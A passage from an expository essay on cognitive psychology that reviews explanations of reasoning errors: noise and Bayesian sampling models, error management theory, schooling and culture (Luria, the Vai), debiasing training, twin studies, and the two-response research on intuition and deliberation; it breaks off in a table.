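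Crupi and Tentori add that when noise systematically distorts people's judgements, those people are still systematically wrong. That seems right. The noise model explains how the errors arise, but it gives no reason why a mind would be better off making them.

### Hedging a small sample

Zhu and colleagues supply a reason. Their model, the Bayesian sampler, has no misreading in it. People recall or imagine a few cases, and then allow for the fact that a few cases are poor evidence. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and knocked it down should not conclude that they will always succeed. A simple correction is to add an imaginary β successes and β failures to the count:

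estimate = (successes + β) ÷ (N + 2β),

where N is the number of real cases. With β = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The correction is equivalent to starting with a prior belief about how probable events tend to be, and a larger β means a prior more concentrated around 0.5.

The average estimate is the same as in the noise model if

d = β ÷ (N + 2β).

A person who samples eight cases with β = 1 has d = 1/10, so 0.05 again becomes 0.14, but the interpretation is very different. Here the pull towards the middle sacrifices some coherence to make estimates from small samples more accurate overall, by the same bias-variance argument that favours simple rules.

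The sampler can produce high error rates on the Linda problem if people examine fewer cases when they have to check each one for two things. Suppose they sample eight cases for "bank teller" and six for "feminist bank teller", with true probabilities of 0.05 and 0.04 as before. Two-thirds of people will find no bank tellers among their eight cases and give the minimum estimate, (0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.10. The minimum estimate for the conjunction is higher, (0 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.125, so all these people will make the error. Some of the others will too, for a total of about 73%. The minimum is higher for the conjunction because finding no matches in a smaller sample is weaker evidence that something is rare. These sample sizes are only an illustration, and a theorist free to choose them could fit a wide range of error rates.

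Zhu and his co-authors qualify the claim that this makes people rational. They describe another correction, just as easy to calculate, that would keep judgements coherent on average and so prevent conjunction errors from exceeding chance. They suspect that people use the cruder one because it doesn't require them to decide exactly what kind of event they are judging. If so, the errors come from a general method that is good but not the best possible.

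### Recent tests

The two models give the same averages for simple events and conjunctions, so researchers have had to find other ways to tell them apart. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students, and then another 84, to estimate the probabilities of different kinds of weather, including conditional probabilities such as the chance of rain on a cold day. In the second experiment, the sampler explained the average answers of 52 of the 84 students better than the noise model did. The sampler also better explained the spread of each student's answers if people draw small samples, but the noise model did better if they draw larger ones.

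Sample size therefore matters a great deal, and *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to measure it. A person who bases each answer on a few cases will give very different answers when asked the same question again, so the variation between answers shows roughly how many cases they used. Researchers can use this estimate instead of choosing a sample size that suits the theory.

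People's judgements about dice pose a problem for all these models. In *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024), people judged the probabilities of dice rolls in five experiments. Their estimates were biased towards a value below 0.5, whereas both models in their usual form predict a bias towards 0.5 itself. The estimates also varied most below 0.5. The sampler can reproduce this variability if people start out expecting low probabilities, though nobody had specified that starting belief beforehand. Tee and colleagues report that the biasing mechanisms in the rival models can't reproduce it.

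Economists have asked whether similar noise explains how people choose between gambles. People tend to overvalue small chances of a prize and undervalue large ones, which looks much like 0.05 becoming 0.14 and 0.95 becoming 0.86. In a 2024 study, Ryan Oprea compared lotteries, which paid the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, with a riskless version, which paid the average of all 100 boxes. If ten boxes held $25 each and the rest were empty, the riskless version paid exactly $2.50. People misjudged its value in much the same way as they misjudged the lotteries, which suggests that the errors came from the difficulty of the calculation rather than from feelings about risk. Critics replied that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that those who understood them treated the two versions differently.

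*Noise and Bias*, an economics talk from March 2026, reports two experiments, one on probability judgements and one on the preference for certainty in lotteries. Neither imprecise calculation (noise) nor simple shortcuts explained the results alone, but a model combining them did. This fits the other evidence, in which noise accounts well for conservatism and for moderate rates of conjunction error. The cases it explains badly are those in which nearly everyone is drawn to the same tempting answer.

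### When one mistake costs more than the other

Error management theory concerns a different cost. Suppose an animal hears a rustle that might be a predator. Fleeing from nothing is a false alarm, and staying put when there is a predator is a miss. If p is the probability of a predator, fleeing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and staying has an expected cost of p × C(miss). The animal should flee when staying would cost more:

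p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm).

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C(false alarm) ÷ [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, so the animal should flee from anything with more than a 1% chance of being a predator. Suppose it hears 1,000 rustles and 20 of them are predators. An animal that always flees makes 980 mistakes and suffers 980 units of harm. One that never flees makes only 20 mistakes but suffers 1,980 units, so it does worse despite being wrong far less often.

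Martie Haselton and David Buss named the theory in 2000, and Haselton and Daniel Nettle extended it in a 2006 review. The clearest examples are bodily defences. In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) list fever, coughing, inflammation and disgust, which often respond to threats that aren't there. They also describe the theory's explanation of superstition, that people see patterns in coincidences because overlooking a real cause used to be worse than believing in a false one.

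Some of Haselton and Nettle's evidence for biased judgement comes from studies of hearing. In John Neuhoff's experiments, people heard a rising sound as changing more in loudness than a falling sound that changed by the same amount. They also judged that an approaching source had stopped closer to them than a departing source that stopped at the same distance. Someone who hears approaching things as nearer than they are has more time to get out of the way. A later study found that rhesus monkeys also pay more attention to rising sounds, as we would expect if the bias evolved long ago.

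Their best-known evidence is about courtship, and it has held up less well. Haselton and Buss argued that a man who misses a woman's interest loses a chance to have children, which is worse in evolutionary terms than being rejected. They predicted that men would therefore overestimate women's sexual interest. They also predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment, because a woman who wrongly trusts a man to stay may have to raise a child alone. The surveys found both patterns, but they compared what one sex thought with what the other reported, and people may not report their intentions accurately.

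In a 2020 study by Anthony Lee and colleagues, 1,226 speed daters rated their interest in each partner and how interested they thought the partner was in them. Men overestimated their partners' interest and women underestimated it. However, the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for people's attitudes to casual sex and their tendency to assume that others felt as they did. On average, the men were more interested than the women, and they assumed their partners shared that interest. The pattern may therefore not require a special adaptation.

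### Cautious action without a biased belief

Deriving the threshold doesn't require assuming a false belief. An animal that knows the chance of a predator is 2% should flee, and can do so without thinking that a predator is likely. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson objected in 2010 that theorists had often observed cautious behaviour and inferred a biased belief behind it. There are "infinitely many ways to accomplish the required behavioural change", including an accurate belief with a low threshold. Boudry and colleagues, who include McKay, give the example of seat belts, which people fasten on every journey without believing that they are about to crash.

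A biased belief can even do harm. If the threshold for acting already reflects how harmful each kind of mistake is, inflating the probability counts that harm twice. Suppose an animal correctly flees when it estimates the chance of danger at 1% or more. If it sees every danger as four times as likely as it is, it will run from rustles with a true chance of danger of just over 0.25%, and most of that running is wasted.

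Haselton joined Dominic Johnson and others in a reply in 2013. They argued that evolution has to work with the brains that already exist, and that those brains may not be able to keep accurate probabilities and weigh them against the harm from each possible mistake for every decision. A built-in bias would then be a substitute that takes less computation. For example, a creature that can act only on what seems more likely than not will flee a 2% risk only if it perceives that risk as more than 50%. Other theorists add that beliefs do more than guide a single choice. A man who overrates his chances may try harder or seem more confident to others, and an accurate belief with a low threshold for acting would not have those effects.

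These replies show that a biased belief could have evolved, but not that one did in any given case. They also make error management depend on limits to thinking, since a mind with unlimited capacity would not need the substitute. To tell a biased belief from an accurate belief combined with cautious action, researchers need to measure beliefs separately from actions, for instance by paying people for accurate probability estimates when nothing else depends on the answer. A cautious person with accurate beliefs should then say 2%. Neuhoff's listeners come closer to meeting this test than the seat-belt wearers do, because they reported what they heard and had no reason to be cautious. Whether a person is excused for holding a false belief that natural selection favored is a separate question.

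### Costs chosen after the fact

Both theories risk explaining any behavior, because any threshold for action is the right one for some ratio of harm between misses and false alarms. If people act at a probability of 20%, a theorist can say that a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, and if they wait until 60%, that the false alarm is more harmful. A theorist can therefore explain both excessive fear and excessive optimism as adaptations by assuming that a different mistake is worse in each case.

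The cost of thinking can be fitted to the results just as freely. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that people adjusted less from starting points they had come up with themselves when they had to remember a string of eight letters. A later version of the anchoring model reproduces this result, but only with a separate cost for each group, which the modellers estimated from the results. They put the cost of one adjustment at 4.58% of the cost of a unit of error for people remembering letters and 0.003% for the others, a roughly 1,500-fold difference. It is reasonable to assume that a memory load raises the cost of thinking, but nobody would have predicted this figure.

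In Lieder and Griffiths's method, when a model's predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions about the task or the mind's limits and tries again. The process can end with people still falling short of the best procedure, provided the assumed limits are realistic. Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a method for producing theories, not a complete theory of the mind. This is a fair defence of the general principle, which no single experiment could refute. It also means that a model's success after several revisions is weak evidence that people use their resources well.

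Particular models can be shown wrong if researchers specify the costs in advance. Lieder and colleagues did this for anchoring by varying the costs of time and error, and the prediction held. The moving-dots task also has a known best stopping point, and people missed it. Error management has passed one such test, in which Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment before looking for the effect. But the costs that matter to error management are those that people's ancestors faced, measured in surviving children, and no one can measure them now. Experimenters can change the stakes today to see whether people adjust, but if people don't, a defender of the theory can always say that the bias was set long ago.

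## The upbringing view: habits of reasoning that are learned

The four explanations so far include little about how people learn the rules they reason with. On the upbringing view, many errors occur because people were never taught the rule a problem requires, or were taught a bad one.

One argument for this view is that probability theory is recent. Pascal and Fermat laid its foundations in letters they exchanged in 1654, so for nearly all of human existence nobody could have learned it. Someone who has never studied it is very unlikely to work out Bayes' rule during an experiment. People who have studied it do better, as graduate students with several statistics courses did on the Linda problem. The view also explains why very large rewards hardly helped the students in Nairobi, since they couldn't apply a rule they had never learned.

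### Missing and misleading mindware

Stanovich uses the term mindware for the learned rules, concepts and strategies that good reasoning draws on. People may make errors because they lack the mindware a problem requires. For example, a doctor who has never learned about base rates has no reason to ask how rare a disease is before interpreting a positive test.

Other mindware is harmful, and Stanovich calls it contaminated. Many gamblers have picked up a belief in a "law of averages", by which black is due after a run of reds. Schools can teach bad habits too. Around 1980, French researchers told young pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of 97 pupils, 76 calculated an age from the two numbers. They had presumably learned that every problem in a maths lesson has an answer, found by combining the numbers given. That habit works on nearly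 all school exercises, so a defender of the ecological view could also cite this example.

### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

If people learn their rules of reasoning at school, adults who never went to school should reason differently. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tested this in the early 1930s in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia, where the government was collectivising farms and opening schools. His book *The Making of Mind* describes five groups, ranging from illiterate women in remote villages to women at a teachers' school. His team talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the test questions as riddles.

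Some of the questions were syllogisms. The interviewer told a 37-year-old villager that cotton can grow only where it is hot and dry, and that England is cold and damp, then asked whether cotton can grow there. The man said he didn't know, because he had never been further than the Kashgar country. The interviewer then told him that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears are there. The man had only ever seen a black bear and would not guess. "We always speak only of what we see," he said. A young Uzbek who was listening said that, going by the interviewer's words, the bears must be white.

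Sorting tasks gave similar results. Shown drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, an illiterate peasant called Rakmat refused to leave out the log, reasoning that tools are no use without wood. People with only a year or two of schooling readily sorted objects by category, and educated people drew the expected conclusions from the syllogisms at once.

Luria concluded that the unschooled villagers reasoned very well about their own affairs but had not learned to use syllogisms to make inferences. They distrusted premises that did not come from their own experience, and they took a general statement as a report about a single case. As a result, they treated the syllogism as three unconnected remarks.

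But the villager who wouldn't discuss the bears gave a good argument. Only someone who had been there could say, and he hadn't been there. Another man, told that there are no camels in Germany and that a certain city is in Germany, answered that the city probably had camels. Readers commenting on Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* point out that he was reasoning validly from his own premises, that a large city will have Kazakhs or Kirghiz living in it and that they keep camels. They add that peasants had good reason to be wary of strange questions from educated outsiders, and that the collective farmers may have done better because they were more willing to cooperate.

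On this reading, the villagers declined the terms of the task rather than failing at logic. Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English edition of Luria's book, takes a similar position. Luria thought schooling and collective work had given people new modes of thought, whereas Cole suspects that people began applying modes they already had to an unfamiliar kind of conversation. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, reviews later research and concludes that unschooled people score at or near the maximum once they accept the terms of the task. One way to get them to do so is to set the problem somewhere nobody could have visited. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned better from strange premises when the story took place on another planet.

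Unwillingness to play along doesn't easily explain one of Luria's observations. He told people that precious metals never rust and that gold is a precious metal, asked whether gold rusts, and had them repeat the whole problem. One person's version began "Precious metals rust," which reverses the first premise, so some villagers may really have had trouble keeping the premises together. Others clearly could keep them together. Luria reports that people who had refused the cotton question would eventually agree, if pressed to go by the words alone, that cotton could not grow in England.

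The evidence therefore favours a narrower version of the upbringing view. Schooling teaches people to reason only from the stated premises and ignore what else they know, which few conversations outside school require. Almost every conflict problem depends on this convention. Educated people also show belief bias, judging whether an argument is valid by what they know about the world, which suggests that they follow the convention imperfectly.

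Luria's data are also thin. He mostly published examples of dialogue rather than counts, and according to Cole, he regarded the work as an extended pilot project. It also had a political purpose, which was to find evidence of the intellectual benefits of socialism. Soviet critics nevertheless thought his findings insulted the peasants, and the book did not appear until 1974.

### Separating schooling from literacy

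Most people who go to school also learn to read there, so either schooling or literacy could explain a change in their reasoning. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, separated the two by studying the Vai of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, which they invented about 150 years before the study and pass on without schools or professional teachers. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could use the script, and they used it mostly for letters, business accounts and lists of who gave what at funerals.

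Scribner and Cole gave more than 700 Vai adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and verbal reasoning tasks. People with more schooling did better. People who could read the Vai script but had not been to school did no better than people who couldn't read at all. In a second round of tests, which again included syllogisms, people who could read the script did slightly better on a few tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but had no general advantage.

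So reading by itself does not seem to change how people reason. Scribner and Cole attribute the effect of schooling to the great deal of practice it gives people in treating each problem as an instance of a general type. They did not assume that people use this skill outside school. Their tests were much like schoolwork, so schooled people may have done better partly because the exercises were familiar. Vai children were also not randomly assigned to school. Brighter or richer children may have been more likely to go, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of schooling.

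### East and West

Richard Nisbett, an American psychologist, thinks culture affects reasoning more deeply than schooling does. In his account, Westerners tend towards analytic thinking, which separates an object from its context, applies formal logic and avoids contradiction. East Asians tend towards holistic thinking, which pays attention to relationships and relies on experience. If he is right, the two groups should make different errors. In 2002 he and his colleagues reported that believability influenced Korean students' judgements of arguments more than American students'.

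Part of the evidence comes from tests like Luria's, in which people say which things belong together. Language Log compares three interpretations of people's answers. Designers of intelligence tests score grouping by category as a sign of ability. Luria, and later the intelligence researcher James Flynn, saw it as a result of modern life, while Nisbett sees it as a lasting difference between West and East. These interpretations are hard to combine, because if grouping by category earns marks on intelligence tests and East Asians are less inclined to do it, they should be at a disadvantage, but they don't appear to be. Mercier, who reviewed Nisbett's experiments, found no difference in kind between the two populations, since both readily think in either style when the context encourages it.

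David Lacko and ten colleagues gave almost a thousand people in 11 countries visual tasks, such as finding a single shape within a pattern or recognising a large pattern made of small parts. Performance did not depend on whether a country was Eastern or Western, and Filipinos closely resembled Slovaks, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). This is further evidence against the idea of two broad styles of thinking that run through everything from perception to logic. It is weaker evidence about reasoning errors, because the tasks did not involve judging arguments or estimating probabilities.

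Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, asked 3,517 people in 12 countries whether they would handle six everyday dilemmas by following their intuition, thinking privately, asking friends or going by the opinion of a crowd. In every society, including two Indigenous communities, people most often preferred to rely on themselves and thought this was the wisest choice. The preference was stronger in cultures that see the self as independent of others. But relying on oneself included both intuition and deliberation, so this result doesn't show which of the two people favour, and people who prefer to deliberate aren't necessarily good at it.

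Bennis (2025), in *Culture-bound heuristics*, challenges the assumption behind comparisons like these that a test measures the same thing everywhere. Experimenters remove cultural content from their problems to isolate basic mental processes, but Bennis uses four case studies to argue that real decisions often can't be separated from local beliefs, practices and people. Researchers who use such problems may therefore see a bias where there is none, or mistake a local rule for a universal one. For example, impatience is sensible in a country with extreme inflation, but a test can score it as a bias. The argument is much less convincing for the bat-and-ball problem, whose correct answer is five cents regardless of culture.

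### Teaching people to reason better

If errors come from missing mindware, teaching should remove them. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett published experiments on the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones. A short lesson with worked examples raised the share of answers that used statistical reasoning from about 42% to about 64%. The researchers also telephoned students on a statistics course, pretending to conduct a survey about sport. Students called at the end of the course gave more statistical answers to some of the questions than students called at the start, although nothing about the call would have reminded them of the classroom. In a later experiment by Fong and Nisbett, trained people still did better than untrained people after two weeks, but by then they did better on the subject matter they had trained with than on other subjects.

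Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported longer-lasting gains in 2015. People played a computer game or watched a video about several biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later, while the video reduced it by about 19% both times. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of problem that the training hadn't covered.

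Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, improved people's reasoning with explanations only a few sentences long. They gave 147 French speakers problems on base rates, conjunctions and sums like the bat-and-ball problem. The trained group did three practice problems of each type and, after each one, read an explanation of the right answer and the tempting wrong one. The control group did the same problems without explanations. On the test problems, people first answered within seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left little room for deliberation, and then answered again with no time limit.

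| Correct answers to conflict problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, quick answer | 37.8% | 82.8% |
| Trained, considered answer | 51.5% | 84.2% |
| Control, quick answer | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| Control, considered answer | 42.8% | 44.2% |

The trained group still chose the intuitive answer on problems where it was correct, so they had not simply learned to distrust whatever came to mind. They also applied what they had learned quickly, with little need to deliberate. But Franiatte and colleagues tested people immediately, on the same three types of problem, so the experiment does not show how long the gains last or whether they spread to other errors. Of the 147 participants, 135 had been to university.

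Still, a brief explanation helped far more here than an incentive of a month's income did in Nairobi, as one would expect if people lacked a rule rather than a motive. Specific lessons also seem to work better than general advice. Urging philosophers to consider other descriptions of a case did not protect them from framing effects, and a short mindfulness course did not reduce biases.

However, curing an error doesn't show what caused it. Aspirin relieves headaches, but a lack of aspirin doesn't cause them. The French participants already knew enough arithmetic to solve the problems, and 95 of them had seen the bat-and-ball problem before. Missing mindware may explain why people fail to reject "ten cents", but it does not explain why that answer comes to mind.

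### Twins who grew up together

If children learn to reason at home, brothers and sisters should end up making similar errors. So should people who share genes, and researchers use twins to tell the two influences apart. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. On the assumption that both kinds of twins have equally similar surroundings,

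identical-twin correlation = genes + shared environment,

fraternal-twin correlation = ½ genes + shared environment.

Subtracting the second line from the first and doubling the result gives heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genes. The share left after genes and shared environment comes from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

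Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*, applied this to the Allais problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais devised to test expected utility theory. People choose twice:

- A: one million dollars for certain, or B: an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing.
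- C: an 11% chance of one million, or D: a 10% chance of five million.

A and B both include an 89% chance of one million, and C and D both include an 89% chance of nothing. With these shared parts removed, both questions offer the same choice between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. A consistent person should therefore choose either A and C or B and D. Of 1,199 Japanese twins, who saw the sums in yen, 49% chose A and D.

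| Pattern | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| B and D | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The last three columns come from the equations above. The best-fitting statistical model gave similar heritabilities of 23% and 36%, with no effect of shared environment. This is only weak evidence against the upbringing view, because the study included just 143 complete pairs of fraternal twins. A model with shared environment and no genes fitted almost as well, and it could not be rejected by the usual standard for either pattern. *Heritability of preferred thinking styles*, a twin study of whether people like to think things through, had the same problem, as its first analysis could not clearly separate the effects of genes from those of shared environment.

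Better evidence comes from a much larger survey of more than 11,000 Swedish twins, reported in *The Behavioral Genetics of Behavioral Anomalies* (Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012). It found that the conjunction fallacy, loss aversion and a preference for default options were all moderately heritable. Shared environment explained only a small part of the differences between people, so the family someone grew up in seems to matter little, at least in Sweden.

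This does not rule out learning. If one twin studies statistics and the other studies law, any difference that makes to their reasoning counts under "everything else". Random answering also counts there, and it is common in the Allais problem. When Shikishima and colleagues gave the problem to 174 people again four months later, only 68% repeated their answers. The twin studies therefore count against the idea that people learn these errors from their parents, but people may still learn to avoid them through a course, a job or a book.

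One small study did find an effect of family upbringing. Researchers in Beijing tested 65 pairs of identical twins and 55 pairs of fraternal twins on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The twins judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and then rated their confidence. Dolan (2024), in *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*, reports that a shared upbringing accounted for more of the twins' similarity than genes did. This would matter if it held up, because people tend to stop thinking once an answer feels right, and a family that taught its children when to doubt themselves could protect them from many different errors. But the sample was small for a twin study, and judging dots is very different from judging arguments.

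### Whether rationality is separate from intelligence

Stanovich argues that intelligence tests miss much of what makes people rational, partly because they don't test for mindware such as probability. If he is right, a clever person can reason badly because they were never taught how to reason well. Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, disagrees, and calls irrationality "one of the best IQ tests available". He analysed data from 1,570 Australian twins who had taken tests of general ability and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems like the bat and ball. Dolan (2025) reports in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* that a single general factor explained performance on both, and that much of the overlap was genetic. Adding a separate factor for rationality did not improve the explanation.

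Other results point to something beyond general ability. *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. The team, which included Frederick and Kahneman, compared eight problems that have a tempting wrong answer with eight equally difficult maths problems that don't. The tempting problems had greater predictive power, and the team traced this advantage to reflection, not skill at maths. This is a more direct test than Bates's, because the two sets differed mainly in whether they had a tempting wrong answer.

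The Cognitive Reflection Test also covers only a small part of rationality. Burgoyne et al. (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 people a wider range of tests and found a correlation of .54 between the two abilities, which means they shared about 29% of their variation. Some of the rationality tests did not correlate with the others. Bates may well be right about the bat-and-ball problem, where nearly everyone can do the arithmetic but must notice that they need it. What a person has learned may matter more for errors such as neglecting base rates, where avoiding the error depends on knowing a particular rule.

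### What heritability leaves out

Heritability describes differences between people in one population at one time, and it can change as those people grow up. One analysis of 11,000 pairs of twins, cited in *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics*, estimated the heritability of general ability at 41% at age 9 and 66% at age 17.

Heritability also doesn't explain an error that everybody makes. If every person in a country got the Linda problem wrong, there would be no differences for genes or upbringing to account for, and a twin study could not identify the cause. Nor does high heritability make an error hard to correct. If a lesson raised everyone's score by 45 points, each pair of twins would be exactly as alike as before, so the heritability would not change despite the improvement.

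Genes may also affect reasoning through schooling. Shikishima and colleagues found that the tendency to choose options B and D, which have the higher average payoff, was genetically correlated with intelligence. They suggest that people with a genetic advantage in intelligence may get more education and so have more chance to learn expected utility theory. In a twin study, the benefit of that education would appear as a genetic effect.

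The effect of schooling is hardest to see where everyone goes to school. Of the Japanese twins, 1% had left after junior high school and 60% had a university education. Their answers can show what produces differences among people with at least nine years of schooling, but not how they would have reasoned with none.

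## Does deliberation correct intuition?

A few sentences of explanation enabled most of the French speakers in the training study to answer conflict problems correctly within seconds. Some people may be able to do this without training. If so, they don't solve the problems as the two-process view describes, by thinking of the tempting answer and then correcting it.

The older evidence doesn't establish whether deliberation corrects intuition. People who solve conflict problems usually take longer than people who fail them, but they may have worked out the right answer slowly without ever considering the wrong one. Crossed-out answers on Frederick's test papers show that some people do correct themselves, but he didn't report how many papers had them.

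### Asking for two answers

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues tested this more directly in 2011 with the two-response method. People first give whatever answer comes to mind, as fast as they can, then see the problem again and take as long as they like over a final answer. Participants hardly ever changed their answers. But only the instructions had discouraged them from deliberating the first time, so some may have done so anyway.

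In the four experiments of *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys (2017) made it harder for people to deliberate before giving their first answer. They used instructions alone, a strict deadline, a task that occupied working memory, or the deadline and the task together. People solved syllogisms and base-rate problems. In one example, 995 IT technicians and 5 professional boxers attend an event, and people know only that one of the guests is strong. The guest is far more likely to be a technician, although "boxer" is the tempting answer. Even if every boxer is strong and only one technician in ten is, there are about 100 strong technicians and 5 strong boxers.

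Bago and De Neys often found that people's first answers were correct, which should rarely happen if people need deliberation to reach the right answer. The results hardly differed between the four experiments. *The Smart System 1* (2019) reports the same finding from seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. In both sets of experiments, more than half of the correct final answers had been correct the first time.

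That figure covers only people who answered correctly. *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* notes that correct final answers are uncommon in these experiments. The results therefore don't contradict the classic explanation of failure, that people have a wrong intuition and keep it.

The Psychologist raised the possibility that people whose first answers were correct had deliberated a little despite the restrictions, or had simply guessed. Guessing seems unlikely, because people gave these answers with high confidence. Deliberation is harder to rule out. De Neys reports that shorter deadlines and heavier memory loads usually made no difference, but concedes that a critic can always ask for stricter limits. No version of the two-process view specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation.

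Researchers have since used the two-response method to study other errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two and fail to notice that it was Noah who took them. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) ran three two-response experiments on this illusion and concluded that the corrective account of it also needs revising.

### Hurrying and slowing down

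*Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested different instructions in an online experiment with 1,706 people. Each person answered 12 questions covering six biases, including base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy.

| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer, in your own time | 58.9% |
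| Reflect deeply before answering | 61.6% |

De Neys argues that people can often reach the supposedly deliberate answer by intuition, because their accuracy fell only from 62% to 52% when they couldn't deliberate. But people could still have deliberated, because, as *Activating reflective thinking* (2020) points out, the experiment used only prompts and no time limits. Some of the 52% must also be lucky guesses, since Lawson and colleagues designed the questions so that people would do at least as well as chance.

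The middle row is the most useful because it shows people who thought as they normally would, a group few earlier studies had included. Compared with them, people who hurried scored 6.7 percentage points lower, and people who reflected scored only 2.7 points higher. That gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for how well people already knew the relevant rules. Telling people to slow down therefore does little to correct their errors.

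Another group answered every question twice, again without a deadline. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.1%, so at most 86% of their correct final answers (50.7 ÷ 59.1) could have been correct at first. In a pilot study with the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, only 8 of 88 people gave the right answer at first and 28 did so after reflecting, so at least 20 of those 28 had corrected a wrong answer. This conflicts with Bago and De Neys's results on the same problem. The lack of a deadline doesn't explain the conflict, because extra time should have made correct first answers more common. How often people correct themselves evidently depends on the problem and how researchers present it, and the bat-and-ball problem may still be a fair example of correction.

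Lawson and colleagues also measured whether people knew the rules. At least a day before giving the hard problems, they asked easy questions with no tempting wrong answer, such as whether Sally's car is more likely to be green or to be green and have Bluetooth speakers. Among people who received no special instruction, those who had missed both easy questions about a rule got 26.5% of the matching hard problems right, compared with 68.5% for those who had answered both correctly. The instruction to reflect helped people who knew the rule no more than it helped the rest, although on the classic view reflection should help most when a person knows the rule.

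### Doubt without correction

Other experiments test whether people who give the tempting answer sense that something is wrong. In the control version of the boxer problem, 995 boxers and 5 technicians attend the event, so the numbers and the description both favour "boxer". Someone who ignored the numbers would find the two versions equally easy. But according to De Neys, in most such studies, people who answer "boxer" in both versions are slower and less confident when that answer is wrong. The difference remains when a deadline or a memory load limits deliberation.

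In 2011, Simon Handley and colleagues asked people to ignore logic and quickly decide whether the conclusion of a syllogism was believable. People took longer and made more mistakes when the conclusion's believability conflicted with its validity. They therefore seem to process validity even when it is irrelevant to the task, which makes it unlikely that they do so only by choice.

However, De Neys cites negative findings by Eoin Travers and colleagues in 2016 and by André Mata and colleagues in 2017. An average slowdown also doesn't mean that everyone who errs has doubts, because a minority who notice the conflict could cause it.

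De Neys attributes these doubts to what he calls logical intuition. Several teams argued in 2022 that people may instead be responding to surface features that usually accompany the right answer. In the boxer problem, for example, people can get the right answer by picking the larger group, without weighing the numbers against the description. De Neys accepts that intuition may compute only a stand-in for logic. He also reports that people who solved the bat-and-ball problem on their first attempt often struggled to justify their answer, though they usually could after deliberating.

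If the surface-cue explanation is right, a "logical intuition" is a heuristic that happens to agree with the norm on these problems, and it should mislead people when the cue and the norm disagree. Suppose the event had 600 technicians and 400 boxers, and strength was ten times as common among the boxers. A strong guest would probably be a boxer. People whose intuition favored the larger group would feel a conflict when they gave this correct answer.

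### What prompts people to deliberate

De Neys has another objection to the classic view, called the switch problem, which doesn't depend on any experiment. Deliberation takes effort, so people should use it only when intuition is likely to fail. On the classic view, people detect such cases through deliberation, by noticing that the intuitive answer conflicts with the right one. But if only deliberation can produce the right answer, they must already have deliberated to notice the conflict.

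Some theorists suppose that people always deliberate a little and think harder when they find a conflict with their intuition. De Neys replies that if a little deliberation is enough to find the right answer, hard thinking is unnecessary, and if it isn't enough, it can't reveal the conflict. Adding a third process to compare the intuitive and deliberate answers doesn't help, because it would still have to wait for the deliberate one. Intuition and deliberation could both run from the start, but then people would waste effort on easy problems. People might also never start deliberating unless something outside them prompts it, which would explain their errors but not how anyone succeeds unprompted.

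This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because people can doubt an answer without having a better one. A weak feeling of rightness could prompt them to think again, and someone who habitually checks sums needs no prompt. But the classic view lacks an efficient signal to trigger deliberation in the cases that matter most, where the wrong answer feels right.

De Neys's solution is that intuition can supply both answers. Most adults have met the relevant principles at school or in daily life, and with enough practice a principle can come to mind without effort. He assigns each intuition a strength between 0 and 1 and defines uncertainty as

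U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the competing intuitions. A person deliberates when U exceeds some threshold. The strengths below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Problem | Strength of tempting answer | Strength of right answer | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, with only one answer in mind | none | 0.9 | 0.1 | Right answer at once |
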